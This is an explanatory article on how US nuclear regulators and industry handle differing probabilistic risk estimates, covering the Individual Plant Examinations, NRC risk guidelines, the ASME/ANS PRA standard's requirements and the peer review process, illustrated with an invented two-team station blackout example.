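# How nuclear regulators check risk estimates that differ from team to team: standards, peer review and independent models

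## Why two teams get different risk numbers for the same plant

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complicated installation will suffer a serious accident. Analysts list the ways an accident can happen, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the frequencies. Nuclear engineers rely on PRA because severe reactor accidents are too rare to measure a single plant's accident rate directly. Instead, analysts estimate the rate from more frequent events, such as operator errors and failures of pumps, valves and diesel engines.

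In the United States, the company licensed to run a nuclear plant (the licensee) builds and owns the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, uses the results as one input to its decisions. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, trace this practice to the late 1970s, shortly after the NRC completed its Reactor Safety Study. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of promoting PRA throughout its work.

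The main output of a risk assessment is the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. Engineers write a CDF of 0.00001 as 1E-5, which means one accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation. Two competent teams can get CDFs for the same plant that differ several-fold or more, without either making an identifiable mistake.

### From initiating events to a frequency

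A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. If cooling water stops reaching the fuel, the fuel overheats and eventually melts. Most of a PRA is an organised search for ways the cooling could stop.

Analysts begin with initiating events, the disturbances that start an accident sequence, such as a pipe break or the loss of offsite power (the plant's connection to the grid). They group events that require the same response from the plant. For each group they draw an event tree, a diagram that splits in two wherever a safety function can work or fail. After a loss of offsite power, the first split might depend on whether the emergency diesel generators start, and a later one on whether someone restores power before the plant's batteries run down. Every path through the tree ends in a stable plant or core damage.

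To draw the tree, analysts have to set the success criteria, which are the minimum equipment and timing they judge enough to prevent core damage in each sequence. For example, they decide whether one pump is enough or two are needed, and whether the equipment is needed within thirty minutes or two hours. They base these decisions on heat and flow calculations, the plant's licensing documents, and judgment.

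A fault tree then takes a single failure from the event tree, say "no diesel power", and works backwards to its causes. It combines them through logic gates, where an AND gate needs every input to fail and an OR gate needs only one. At the bottom are basic events with a probability attached. A pump fails to start, a valve is out for maintenance, an operator misses a step (the last of these carries a human error probability). Software combines the event trees and fault trees and extracts the cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that together lead to core damage. The frequency of a cut set is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure in it:

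CDF ≈ sum, over all cut sets, of (initiating event frequency × probability of failure 1 × probability of failure 2 × …)

The sum is a close approximation when the individual probabilities are small. The multiplication matters more here because modest disagreements about each factor become a large disagreement about the product.

### An invented example

An imaginary plant has two emergency diesel generators. One way its core could be damaged is a station blackout, in which the plant loses offsite power, both diesels fail, and nobody restores power in time. Two imaginary teams estimate how often that would happen.

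| Input | Team A | Team B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power, per year | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Both diesels fail | 0.0035 | 0.0025 | 1.4 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| Core damage from this sequence, per year | 1.05E-5 | 7.5E-7 | 14 |

Both teams agree that each diesel fails one time in twenty, so the probability that both fail independently is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Team A adds 0.001 for common-cause failure, in which one cause, such as contaminated fuel or the same faulty repair on both engines, disables several redundant components. Team B reviewed the industry's record of such events and concluded that none of them could happen at this plant. For grid failures, Team A uses regional data that includes some bad storms, while Team B uses the plant's own quieter history. Team A assumes the batteries last four hours. Team B assumes that operators will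 switch off unneeded loads to make them last eight, which gives the grid operator longer to restore the line.

An experienced analyst could defend every one of these choices. No input differs by more than a factor of about 3.3, but the results differ by a factor of 14 because all the differences happen to push the result in the same direction. Differences can also offset each other. If Team B had put the chance of failing to restore power at 0.3, its result would have been 7.5E-6, close to Team A's, and anyone comparing only the final results would have concluded that the teams agreed.

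A real plant has many accident sequences, so a disagreement about one can look much smaller in the total. If both teams put all other accidents at 2E-5 a year, their total CDFs would be about 3.1E-5 and 2.1E-5, a ratio of roughly 1.5. The factor of 14 still matters for any question about the diesels.

### Design, data and modelling choice

When two published core damage frequencies (CDFs) differ, some of the gap may reflect real differences between the plants. A plant with three diesel generators and two grid connections ought to have a lower blackout frequency than a plant with two generators and one connection. A regulator wants to see that difference and would lose useful information if a standard method removed it.

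Teams can also use different data. Analysts choose between their own plant's records, which are specific to that plant but limited, and industry-wide averages, which draw on more data but may describe different equipment. Teams also make different modelling choices, such as which initiating events to leave out, which success criteria to adopt, whether to assume a pump keeps running in a hot room, and how much credit to give operators for improvising. In the invented example, both teams study the same plant, so the whole factor of 14 is team-to-team spread caused by differences in data and modelling choices. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran benchmark exercises in which several teams modelled the same plant system, and their answers differed widely.

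Comparisons across a fleet are harder to interpret. Each plant has its own design and, usually, its own team, so the causes of different risk numbers are difficult to separate. The NRC faced this problem in the 1990s.

### The Individual Plant Examinations

In August 1985 the NRC issued a policy statement on severe accidents, those that go beyond what designers had planned for. In November 1988 it asked every licensee for an Individual Plant Examination, a search for weak points specific to the plant. *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, by Camp, Dingman and colleagues, summarises the 75 submittals, which covered 108 reactor units. The examinations dealt with events arising inside the plant at full power, including internal flooding, and left earthquakes and other external hazards to a separate programme. All the licensees chose to use PRA for the core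 damage part. The search for vulnerabilities therefore also produced CDFs for plants across the fleet, calculated by dozens of teams with no common standard.

The fullest account of the differences is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Individual Plant Examination Program* (NUREG-1560), published as a draft for comment in November 1996 and in final form in December 1997. The reviewers sorted the reactors by type. Boiling water reactors (BWRs) make steam in the reactor vessel, while pressurized water reactors (PWRs) keep the reactor water liquid and pass its heat to a second circuit. In the draft, the oldest group of BWRs had core damage frequencies from 4E-6 to 5E-5 a year, a factor of about twelve. The next and largest group, 21 units of the BWR 3/4 type, ranged from 9E-8 to 8E-5, a factor of nearly 900. A few outliers account for most of that spread, and most of the group lay within a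 factor of ten. Both groups averaged 2E-5.

PWRs had higher CDFs on average than BWRs, with considerable overlap, partly because BWRs have more systems for injecting water and can lower their pressure more easily to use them. Among PWRs, Camp and colleagues found that Westinghouse plants with three cooling loops generally had the highest reported CDFs and Babcock & Wilcox plants the lowest, but the difference between those two averages was about as large as the variation within either group. Reactor type therefore explained only part of the variation. The reviewers attributed the rest to differences in supporting systems, such as electrical power and cooling water, in modelling assumptions, and in data, including human error probabilities.

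### The assumptions the reviewers blamed

The NRC's reviewers thought that success criteria probably had one of the largest effects on results among the modelling issues they listed. Some licensees used the pessimistic equipment requirements in their licensing documents, while others ran realistic calculations and found that less equipment would do. Teams also defined core damage differently. For PWRs, some used a fuel cladding temperature of 2,250°F and others used any sustained uncovering of the core. For BWRs, one definition treated the core as safe if it was more than two-thirds covered, and another if the water was more than two feet above the bottom of the fuel. Many submittals gave no definition. The choice of definition hardly matters for large pumps, but for a small pump that restores the water level slowly, it can determine whether a sequence counts as an accident.

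Hope Creek, a BWR in New Jersey, shows how much one criterion can affect a result. The plant has four diesel generators, which should make a blackout unlikely, but its licensee reported the highest blackout CDF in its group, 3E-5 a year, about three-quarters of the plant's total CDF. The licensee had assumed that losing two cooling water pumps would disable all four diesels. Its preliminary calculations later indicated that, if operators intervened, it would take the loss of four pumps to disable them.

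Teams also disagreed about whether equipment would keep working in conditions it wasn't designed for. Some licensees assumed that batteries would last only one or two hours in a blackout, while others assumed fifteen or more. Some assumed that pumps drawing from an overheated pool would fail, while others concluded that theirs would keep running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviewers suspected that judgments like these mattered more than how detailed a team's fault trees were.

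The reviewers found that probabilities for the same kind of equipment failure differed by well over a factor of ten, and that common-cause data also differed widely. Several licensees, like Team B in the example, had excluded industry events as "not credible" at their own plants. Estimates of how often a BWR 3/4 loses offsite power ranged from 0.0056 a year at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania to 0.142 at Pilgrim in Massachusetts, a factor of 25. Weather and grid layout surely explain some of that difference.

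Human error probabilities varied most of all, often by as much as a factor of 100 for similar actions in an accident. For one important BWR action, lowering the reactor's pressure by hand so that low-pressure pumps can inject water, the reviewers found failure probabilities from about 0.1 down to 0.0001 among the BWR 3/4 plants. Camp and colleagues thought much of this variation had reasonable explanations. One plant's low figure, for instance, applied to a slow accident in which operators had up to four hours to act. But they also warned that "consistency does not necessarily imply validity", since a team that simply assumes its plant is average will get a number like everyone else's. They added that many licensees had not done high-quality analyses of human error.

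The choice of software was not a source of the differences. The reviewers also thought that truncation, the practice of discarding cut sets below some threshold to save computing time, was unlikely to be a major one. A thousand discarded cut sets at 1E-10 a year each add up to only 1E-7 a year.

Pilgrim and Susquehanna both reported a negligible contribution from station blackout, but the figures alone don't show that Pilgrim's rested largely on equipment and Susquehanna's mostly on judgment. Pilgrim had a separate offsite power source, an extra diesel installed specifically for blackouts, good records for all three of its diesels, and batteries that could last thirteen hours or more if operators shed loads. Susquehanna had useful equipment too, including a mobile generator for recharging batteries, but its figure was low mainly because the licensee had judged common-cause failure of the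 diesels and of their cooling water pumps to be unimportant. The licensee made similar judgments throughout the submittal. It left out common-cause failure of the low-pressure injection pumps, assumed that operators would always start the backup shutdown system when needed, and used a human error method that produced the lowest probability of failing to depressurise of any BWR. Susquehanna was the low outlier in its group.

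The reviewers could not always tell either, because they worked from summaries and the NRC had not asked licensees to submit their fault trees. They accepted that much of the variation in success criteria came from real design differences, but noted that the justification was not always clear. The examinations show that modelling choices affected the results, in some cases by a great deal. But because each submittal came from one team studying its own plant, the examinations cannot show how much two teams would have differed on the same reactor, and the factor of 900 does not measure that difference.

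### What a numerical limit does to the problem

The spread between teams' estimates was tolerable as long as licensees used PRA to look for weak points, because finding a badly placed cooling pipe is useful whether the team's CDF is 1E-5 or 5E-5. The spread mattered more once the NRC began to accept PRA results as grounds for altering a plant's licence conditions, for example by testing valves less often. The NRC announced its main guidance, Regulatory Guide 1.174, in August 1998. The third revision, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), limits the change in CDF, meaning the difference between the estimates with and without the proposed alteration. A request must also satisfy matching limits, ten times lower, for large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated frequency of accidents in which a large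 amount of radioactivity escapes early.

| Increase in CDF, per reactor per year | Increase in LERF, per reactor per year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1E-6 | Below 1E-7 | Considers the request without requiring a calculation of the plant's total; if the total looks considerably higher than 1E-4 (CDF) or 1E-5 (LERF), the focus shifts to reducing it |
| 1E-6 to 1E-5 | 1E-7 to 1E-6 | Considers the request only if the licensee can reasonably show a total below 1E-4 (CDF) or 1E-5 (LERF) |
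| Above 1E-5 | Above 1E-6 | Does not normally consider the request |

Suppose the imaginary plant's owner asks for a change in diesel maintenance that would double the chance of both diesels failing. This would double the frequency of the sequence, so the increase equals the original figure. Team A reports an increase of 1.05E-5, which is larger than the NRC would normally consider. Team B reports 7.5E-7, which falls in the most lenient band. The two estimates can fall on either side of the middle band because they differ by a factor of fourteen and the band spans only a factor of ten.

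The NRC treats these boundaries as approximate. In the guide it calls the values "indicative" and reminds users that calculated risk depends on the model's assumptions and approximations. Its staff also consider safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection), and they examine results near a boundary more closely. But where a licensee may approve changes to its own plant without asking the NRC first, a result over the boundary counts as a failure to meet the guidelines. A result far below the boundary can qualify for a simpler analysis, so the team that makes the most optimistic assumptions may also be asked the fewest questions about them.

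Error bars do not resolve the difference between the two teams' numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates parameter uncertainty, which concerns inputs such as failure rates, from model uncertainty, which concerns how to represent something, such as human performance or common-cause failure. Teams routinely carry parameter uncertainty through the calculation and report an average result, but for model uncertainty they more typically pick one assumption. Team B's error bars would therefore reflect its doubts about how often a single diesel generator fails, but not the possibility that Team A is right about common causes. A third category, completeness uncertainty, covers what nobody has modelled. The NRC gives the example of how a plant's management influences its safety, which analysts cannot yet assess explicitly.

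Under the guide, the licensee addresses this by testing its result against reasonable alternative assumptions, meaning ones that are broadly accepted among specialists and at least as well founded as the original. This requires some agreement about what an acceptable model contains. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group critical of the industry's risk studies, complained that there was none. It said the NRC made plant owners do the calculations but had failed to set minimum standards for them.

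## Writing the standard: what the ASME/ANS requirements fix and what they leave open

In April 2002, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a minimum standard for PRAs that model accidents starting inside a plant at full power. ASME and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) now maintain the standard through a joint committee. The NRC decides which edition it accepts, and with what exceptions.

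More than 200 people from four continents work on the committee, according to the front matter of ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). Outsiders can comment on drafts and attend meetings. In 2024, people from the nuclear industry led the committee, which decides what the industry's risk models must contain. Its two chairs and two vice-chairs came from two power companies, Energy Harbor and the Tennessee Valley Authority, and two reactor suppliers, GE Hitachi and Westinghouse.

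### Elements, requirements and categories

The standard has a separate part for each hazard, such as internal events, fires, earthquakes and high winds. It does not cover sabotage or terrorism, as ASME noted when it launched the 2024 edition. Each part has technical elements that correspond roughly to the steps of a PRA. Each element has a few high-level requirements, which state its aims in general terms. The supporting requirements under these are numbered items that a reviewer can check one at a time.

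In its regulatory guide *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2009), the NRC comments on the 2009 edition and lists its requirements by number. A count of that list gives 40 high-level requirements and about 250 supporting requirements for internal events alone.

| Technical element | What analysts work out | High-level requirements | Supporting requirements |
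|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events (IE) | What can start an accident, and how often | 4 | 33 |
| Accident sequences (AS) | What can follow each initiating event | 3 | 21 |
| Success criteria (SC) | The minimum equipment and timing that prevent core damage | 3 | 14 |
| Systems (SY) | How each safety system can fail | 3 | 42 |
| Human reliability (HR) | Where people can go wrong, and how likely that is | 9 | 35 |
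| Data (DA) | Failure probabilities for equipment | 5 | 33 |
| Quantification (QU) | The total CDF and what contributes most to it | 6 | 35 |
| Large early release (LE) | Which accidents release a lot of radioactivity early | 7 | 41 |

The codes work like addresses. IE-C12 is the twelfth supporting requirement under the third high-level requirement for initiating events.

A team can meet a requirement despite a few omissions. Suppose analysts must define the boundary of each component, such as where a pump ends and its control circuit begins, and they overlook a few components. The NRC treats the requirement as met, although the licensee must still fix the gaps or show that they don't affect the decision at hand. If the analysts defined no boundaries at all, they have not met the requirement.

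Some supporting requirements come in grades, which the standard calls capability categories. Until 2022 there were three, which differed in level of detail, in how specific the analysis was to the plant, and in realism. AS-A9, for example, concerns calculations of temperature, pressure and timing during an accident. At Category I a team may use generic calculations, such as a reactor vendor's results for a whole class of plants. Category II requires realistic calculations, which may come from a similar plant. Category III required realistic calculations for the team's own plant.

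The NRC equated Categories I, II and III with the bare minimum, current good practice and the state of the art, and expected Category II to be enough for most decisions. A PRA as a whole has no single category, because a team can meet one requirement at Category I and another at Category II. The category needed depends on the decision. Most requirements are the same in all three categories. In the 2003 version, this was true of roughly 140 of about 200 supporting requirements, going by the list in the NRC's *PRA Quality for MSPI*, a draft report on a plant performance index.

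### The wording of three requirements

IE-C12 requires a team to compare its initiating event frequencies with generic data sources. The 2009 wording begins "COMPARE results and EXPLAIN differences", with capitals marking the actions a reviewer should look for. The requirement sets no limit on the size of a difference, so a team whose estimate is a fifth of the industry average can meet it with a good enough explanation.

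For human error probabilities (HEPs), HR-G6 in the 2003 version requires analysts to "CHECK the consistency of the post-initiator HEP quantifications". Post-initiator actions are those that operators take after an accident has started. The analysts compare their probabilities with each other and judge whether they look reasonable, given the plant's procedures and history. The check is useful, but because it covers only one plant, a team that had made every probability ten times too low could still find them consistent.

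DA-D5, which covers common-cause failure, is more specific. Category I allows the beta-factor approach, which uses a single number for the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. Category II requires one of four models for the common-cause events that matter most to the result: the alpha factor, basic parameter, multiple Greek letter or binomial failure rate model. A team can use another method if it shows evidence that others have reviewed or verified it. Category III extended this rule to every common-cause event in the PRA.

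DA-D5 narrows the choice of common-cause model but doesn't supply the model's parameter values. In the invented example, Team A's allowance of 0.001 for common causes amounts to a beta factor of 0.001 / 0.05, or 2%. A team with a factor of 5% would add 0.0025, and its estimate of the probability of losing both diesels would be about 0.005 instead of 0.0035.

### From the 2002 edition to the 2024 edition

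ASME amended its standard in 2003, 2005 and 2007, while ANS issued separate standards for external hazards and for fires. The two societies merged all three standards in 2008 and issued addenda to the combined standard in 2009. In May 2024, *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022 with Focus on Fire PRA* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024) still described the 2009 addenda as the version the NRC endorsed, although the societies had published newer versions in 2013, 2022 and 2024.

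The 2022 edition, RA-S-1.1-2022, was a substantial rewrite whose biggest change was to remove Category III throughout. ASME explained that Category II already requires refined and realistic analysis of whatever matters most to risk, and that a document of minimum requirements doesn't need to go further. ANS gave the same reason for dropping the category from the companion standard on radioactive releases. The NRC had earlier said that some decisions might need Category III for particular requirements. Under the new edition, the NRC would have to describe that extra work itself.

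The total number of supporting requirements rose considerably, but the number for fire fell from 169 to 139. Jung and colleagues, of South Korea's atomic energy research institute, saw the fire revisions mainly as generalisation and consolidation. Nine requirements about selecting electrical cables became one, and the phrase "by using a structured and systematic process" replaced much of the detail. Jung and colleagues thought such changes would make the standard more efficient to use, but the changes also leave a reviewer with fewer specific things to check.

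The 2022 text became firmer in other places. The committee consolidated the rules for leaving minor contributors out of a PRA. Under one of those rules, analysts may drop an item that contributes less than 1% of its group's total, or less than 1E-8 a year to CDF and 1E-9 a year to LERF. Together, the dropped items may contribute no more than 5% of the group's total. The committee also added requirements to identify or document sources of model uncertainty in nearly every element of a fire PRA. A new appendix defines the action verbs, mainly for readers whose first language isn't English.

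The 2024 edition mostly corrects wording and references. It expands only two requirements, both on human reliability. HR-G3 lists the conditions analysts must consider when estimating an operator's chance of failing, such as how clear the instruments are and how complex the response is. HR-H2 governs when analysts may credit operators with recovering a failed function.

### Prescribing tasks and leaving methods open

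The standard prescribes tasks but, with exceptions such as DA-D5, leaves the choice of method open, which is why the NRC calls it "not prescriptive". Methods are covered in separate guidance documents, such as the NRC's good practices for human reliability analysis and a two-volume fire manual that the NRC wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body.

The best argument for leaving the choice of method open is that methods improve. One of the principles behind the standard is that it should be a living document and should not impede research. New editions appear slowly, so if the 2009 addenda had named a single method for every task, American licensees would still have been using those methods fifteen years later. Instead, a team can adopt a better way of estimating human error as soon as it can defend it. The 2022 edition added a section on how to judge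 whether a newly developed method is good enough.

Plants also differ. Two reactors on one site may share diesel generators or cooling water, and one storm can cut the grid connection to both. A method suited to a single reactor would miss these shared risks, so the standard requires teams at multi-unit sites to include events that affect more than one reactor but lets them choose the method.

The drawback is that two models can both conform to the standard and still disagree. In 2004 and early 2005 the NRC sent reviewers to five plants to try out the 2003 version of the standard. *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program* (Tschiltz, 2005) describes the standard as specifying "what should be done, but not how to do it". The reviewers thought this was fine for most of a PRA because the methods were well established, but they wanted more guidance in four areas.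 One was the treatment of sites with several reactors, where they found at least one missing initiating event at every such site. Another was the use of fault trees to estimate how often a support system such as cooling water fails and starts an accident. A knowledgeable engineer could build such a tree from the standard's requirements, but the requirements did little to ensure that two engineers would build similar ones. The other two were the harsh conditions that accidents create inside a plant and the identification of key uncertainties and assumptions.

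The wording also caused some trouble. Tschiltz concluded that the standard was mostly unambiguous, but a requirement with several action verbs could leave readers unsure what counted as meeting it. Most of the plants marked the requirement to document any use of expert judgment as not applicable, because they took "expert judgment" to mean a formal panel of experts. The reviewers pointed out that judgment is used throughout a PRA.

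The line between tasks and methods is also less clear than the principle suggests, because a well-chosen task can rule out a weak method without naming it. HR-D3 concerns mistakes that workers make before an accident, such as leaving a valve closed after maintenance. At Category II, it required analysts to consider the quality of the written procedures and the layout of the controls, but it named no method. The reviewers noted that ASEP, a widely used quick method, cannot account for those factors, while THERP, an older and more detailed one, can consider at least some of them. Analysts who used ASEP therefore could not claim Category II. The committee could have written more requirements this way.

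### The two teams under the standard

The two imaginary teams in the first section disagreed about three inputs to the same blackout sequence, and their results differed by a factor of 14. Suppose reviewers require both teams to meet Category II.

They would almost certainly object that Team B left out common-cause failure of the diesels. SY-B1 covers the inclusion of common-cause failures in the system models, and the diesel generators are among the first places a reviewer would look. Once Team B adds an event with a probability of 0.001, it accounts for about 1.4% of the team's total CDF. Under the NRC's guide, any event above 0.5% is significant, so the Category II rule in DA-D5 applies and Team B has to use a recognised model. Suppose Team B arrives at the same figure as Team A.

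The grid data are harder to object to. Team B has to compare its estimate of 0.01 losses a year with industry data and explain why it is lower, and it has an explanation, since its plant really has had a quieter history. Reviewers might still press both teams to combine the two kinds of evidence. For equipment failures, Category II requires a Bayesian update, a calculation that starts from industry data and adjusts it in the light of the plant's own record, and analysts commonly treat initiating events in the same way. In the simplest version, they add up the events and the years:

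updated frequency = (industry events + plant events) / (industry years + plant years)

Suppose the plant has run for 50 years without losing the grid. Team B obtained its 0.01 by counting those zero events as half an event, a common convention. Both teams now combine the plant's record with the regional average of 0.03. Team A gives the regional data the weight of three events in 100 years and gets 3/150, or 0.020. Team B thinks the region is a poor guide to its own site, so it gives the data the weight of one event in 33 years and gets 1/83, or 0.012. The results differ by a factor of 1.7, even though the teams used the same average, plant record and formula, because each team had to judge how much the regional data should count.

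The third disagreement is about how long the batteries last. The standard requires teams to model how a blackout develops over time, including when the batteries run down. Team B relies on operators to switch off unneeded loads, so it must now estimate the chance that they fail to do so. If that chance is one in ten, Team B's probability that nobody restores power in time becomes 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.037. Team A may keep its four-hour assumption as a cautious simplification if it documents it, and reviewers would probably accept both teams' answers.

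| Input | Team A before | Team A after | Team B before | Team B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power, per year | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Both diesels fail | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.037 |
| Core damage from this sequence, per year | 1.05E-5 | 7.0E-6 | 7.5E-7 | 1.6E-6 |

The ratio between the teams falls from 14 to about 4.5. If the owner asks for the maintenance change that doubles the chance of losing both diesels, the two estimates of the increase in CDF now fall in the same band of the NRC's guidelines, between 1E-6 and 1E-5. If more lenient reviewers corrected only the common-cause failure, Team B's figure would be 1.05E-6, and the teams would still be a factor of ten apart.

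The 2003 version of the standard had a remedy for disagreements like the one about the batteries. QU-E2 required a team to identify its key sources of model uncertainty, and at Category II, QU-E4 required it to recalculate the results under different assumptions, both one at a time and in combination. Team B would have had to show what happens if the batteries last only four hours. But none of the five plants in the NRC's trial met QU-E2, and only one met QU-E4, at Category I. Tschiltz found that most of the PRAs identified no significant uncertainties or assumptions. By 2009 the requirements were weaker. The NRC's staff observed in their comments on that year's edition that it did not require sensitivity studies on the basic model. The licensee is now responsible for those studies when it uses the PRA for a particular decision.

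### The 2004 task group on the variability that remains

In late 2004 the NRC had to decide how much it could rely on PRAs that met the standard. It was preparing the mitigating systems performance index (MSPI), which rates a plant's main safety systems, including emergency power and high-pressure injection. The index weights equipment failures by the equipment's importance in the licensee's own PRA, and a system's rating changes colour after enough failures. If the emergency diesel generators have low importance in its PRA, a licensee can therefore have more generator failures before the rating changes.

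The agency formed a task group of three of its own specialists and two from industry to decide what PRA quality the index needed. Its members had written and reviewed PRAs, and some had helped write the standard. In *Recommendations of the MSPI PRA Quality Task Group* (Parry, 2004), they reported that even when a PRA meets the standard at the specified categories, "there will still be variability in the methods used by different licensees", and gave human error probabilities as the example.

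The group did not think that everything varied. In its experience, analysts across the industry grouped initiating events and drew event trees and fault trees in much the same way, with the exception of initiating events caused by failed support systems. The trouble lay in a limited set of inputs and assumptions, which the group listed system by system. For emergency power, the list included:

- how often a plant loses the grid, and for how long
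- how long the batteries last, including any credit for switching off loads
- credit for power from a neighbouring reactor or a gas turbine
- common-cause failure of the diesels

The group's list includes all three of the imaginary teams' disagreements. For other systems, the group named the chance that operators fail to lower the reactor's pressure, the credit for improvised water sources such as fire pumps, and whether equipment rooms need cooling. At some pressurized water reactors, operators can cool the core by injecting water and releasing it through relief valves. The result for those reactors depends partly on whether the team thinks one open valve is enough or two are needed.

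Parry distinguished two sources of this variability. The first is how much detail a team chooses to model. The supporting requirements don't specify how much credit to give a fire pump as a backup water source, so one licensee models it and another leaves it out. The group saw no reason to reject either PRA, provided that any credit was properly justified. The second source is the choice of method for estimating human error probabilities. Two teams could both do Category II work on the same operator action and get different answers because they used different methods, and the group considered the choice among methods "to some extent subjective". The NRC draft reported that licensees' probabilities for the failure to lower reactor pressure by hand varied over almost two orders of magnitude. The final version says only that they can vary significantly.

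The index could tolerate some of this, because the group judged that the PRA results used in it had to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three. The imaginary teams would miss that target. For them, the importance of losing both diesels is the frequency of grid loss multiplied by the chance that nobody restores power in time. After the corrections, this comes to 0.002 for Team A and 0.00044 for Team B, again a factor of 4.5 apart.

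The NRC worried most that teams would underestimate a system's importance, because nobody at the plant would have much reason to object. If a team overestimated it, the system's rating would change colour too soon and the licensee would have every reason to complain.

The group accepted that variability would persist unless someone prescribed more. It considered defining an acceptable range for each disputed input, so reviewers could identify any licensee whose figure fell outside it. It decided against this because there were many inputs, the work was beyond its resources, and an unusual value for one input might hardly affect the index. Instead, it chose 41 supporting requirements for licensees to check their own PRAs against. It also proposed comparing Birnbaum importance, the change in CDF per unit change in a component's failure probability, across plants of similar design. The NRC would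 then review any licensee whose figures were much lower than the others' for no clear reason.

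## Running a peer review: who reviews, what they record and how findings are closed

The standard requires a licensee to have its PRA peer reviewed by experienced analysts who did not build it. The reviewers grade the PRA against the standard's supporting requirements and record its defects. The NRC can then concentrate on those defects and on the most important assumptions instead of reviewing the whole model.

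Sunil Weerakkody, a senior NRC adviser on risk assessment, recalled at a meeting of the agency's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2020) that in 2003 the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, wanted to settle what quality of PRA the agency should expect. Licensees could submit entire PRAs for NRC staff to review, or peer reviewers could do most of the checking. The agency chose peer review, with the industry's support.

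Reactor owners' groups, associations of companies that run similar reactors, had already developed a review programme. In April 2000 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, sent the NRC a guide to the programme, NEI 00-02. By 2002 the groups had been running reviews for several years, as the NRC noted in a draft guide. The earliest reviews came before the ASME standard, so the reviewers used the industry's own criteria. The revised guide, NEI's *Industry PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2006), included a procedure for comparing those results with the standard, so licensees did not have to start again.

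More guides followed as the standard grew. NEI's *Process for Performing Follow-on PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME PRA Standard* (2005) covered repeat reviews, a 2008 draft covered fire, and NEI (2012) covered external hazards such as earthquakes and floods. NEI 17-07 then combined them. New reactor types not cooled by ordinary water have a separate guide, NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews* (2020), known as NEI 20-09.

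A late draft of NEI 17-07 is unusually informative about how reviews work in practice. When Anderson (2018), a technical adviser at NEI, sent it to the NRC, it still had 72 margin comments from NRC staff, many of them blunt.

### Choosing the reviewers

The licensee asks an owners' group or a contractor to organise the review. Reviewers come from utilities, reactor suppliers and consulting firms. In Anderson's draft, each member needs at least five years in the nuclear field and three years in PRA or in the subject under review. Members should also have worked on at least one PRA of the same type. The team should be large enough that more than one person knows each key part of the PRA.

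| | Operating reactors (NEI 17-07 draft) | New reactor types (NEI 20-09) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended team | 5 to 8 people | 2 to 8 people |
| Leader's experience | At least 10 years in nuclear PRA | At least 5 years in nuclear PRA or similar work |
| Work before the visit | About 1 week | Up to 4 weeks for a single hazard |
| Visit | 1 week | Normally 1 week |

For an operating reactor, a team of five to eight people therefore spends a total of 10 to 16 person-weeks on the review, not counting the report or the licensee's preparation.

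The draft automatically excludes only people who worked on the PRA under review. An analyst from another plant owned by the same company can take part, and so can a contractor currently doing other work for the licensee. A reviewer who has some association with one part of the PRA may review a different part if the licensee agrees and the report records it. The licensee approves every member of the review team.

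NEI argues that complete independence is hard to combine with enough expertise. This is fair, since most people who have built a nuclear PRA work in the industry or have worked for it. But the independence rules don't address the incentives of a reviewer from another utility, who may expect the licensee's analysts to review that utility's PRA one day, or of a contractor, who may hope for more work from the licensee.

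The NRC's staff complained more about qualifications. The draft allowed an observer, who attends to learn, to join the team during the review if they turned out to be qualified. The staff wanted to remove this option. They wrote that the few times someone had questioned a reviewer's qualifications, an updated résumé had followed. NEI kept the option in its 2020 guide for new reactor types but added a requirement that the review report mention any observer who joins the team.

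### The week on site

Before the visit, the licensee assesses its own PRA. For each supporting requirement, it states which capability category it thinks it has met, why, and where the evidence is. The reviewers start from this self-assessment and then examine the documents themselves. The NRC's staff approved of the description of the self-assessment but said that the few they had seen gave only the licensee's grade for itself. Reviewers then have to find the evidence on their own, which makes the review week harder.

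Anderson's draft includes a sample timetable. The team meets on Sunday evening to go over the process and calibrate its judgments. On Monday morning the licensee presents its PRA, and in the afternoon some of the reviewers walk through the plant. For the rest of the week, groups of two or three work through the technical elements and brief the licensee daily. On Friday the team settles open questions, considers the licensee's response and presents its preliminary results. A representative of the licensee can sit with the reviewers all week to answer questions, but leaves when they formally agree on grades.

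A team reviewing all of the roughly 250 supporting requirements for internal events must settle about 50 a day. NEI describes the review as a sampling process, and the standard says that reviewers "need not assess all aspects of the PRA against all requirements". The NRC's staff objected several times that every requirement must get at least some review. If a team skipped one, it would write no finding, and anyone who later saw only the findings would not know it had been skipped. Anderson replied that NEI could not edit a direct quotation from the standard. But her revised draft requires a full review to cover every requirement or record why it does not apply, and NEI 20-09 has a similar rule. Reviewers can still sample within a requirement, for example by checking only some of the fault trees.

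The whole team agrees on a capability category for each requirement, though the draft requires only a majority in one passage and unanimity in another. A reviewer who disagrees can have the dissent recorded, but not as a finding. NEI wanted dissents recorded only in exceptional cases, calling this "a highly undesirable situation" from the licensee's point of view. The NRC's staff thought that a failure to agree should itself produce some type of finding. Whether a dissent counts as a finding matters because licensees send their findings to the NRC with an application, whereas the full report is generally the licensee's property.

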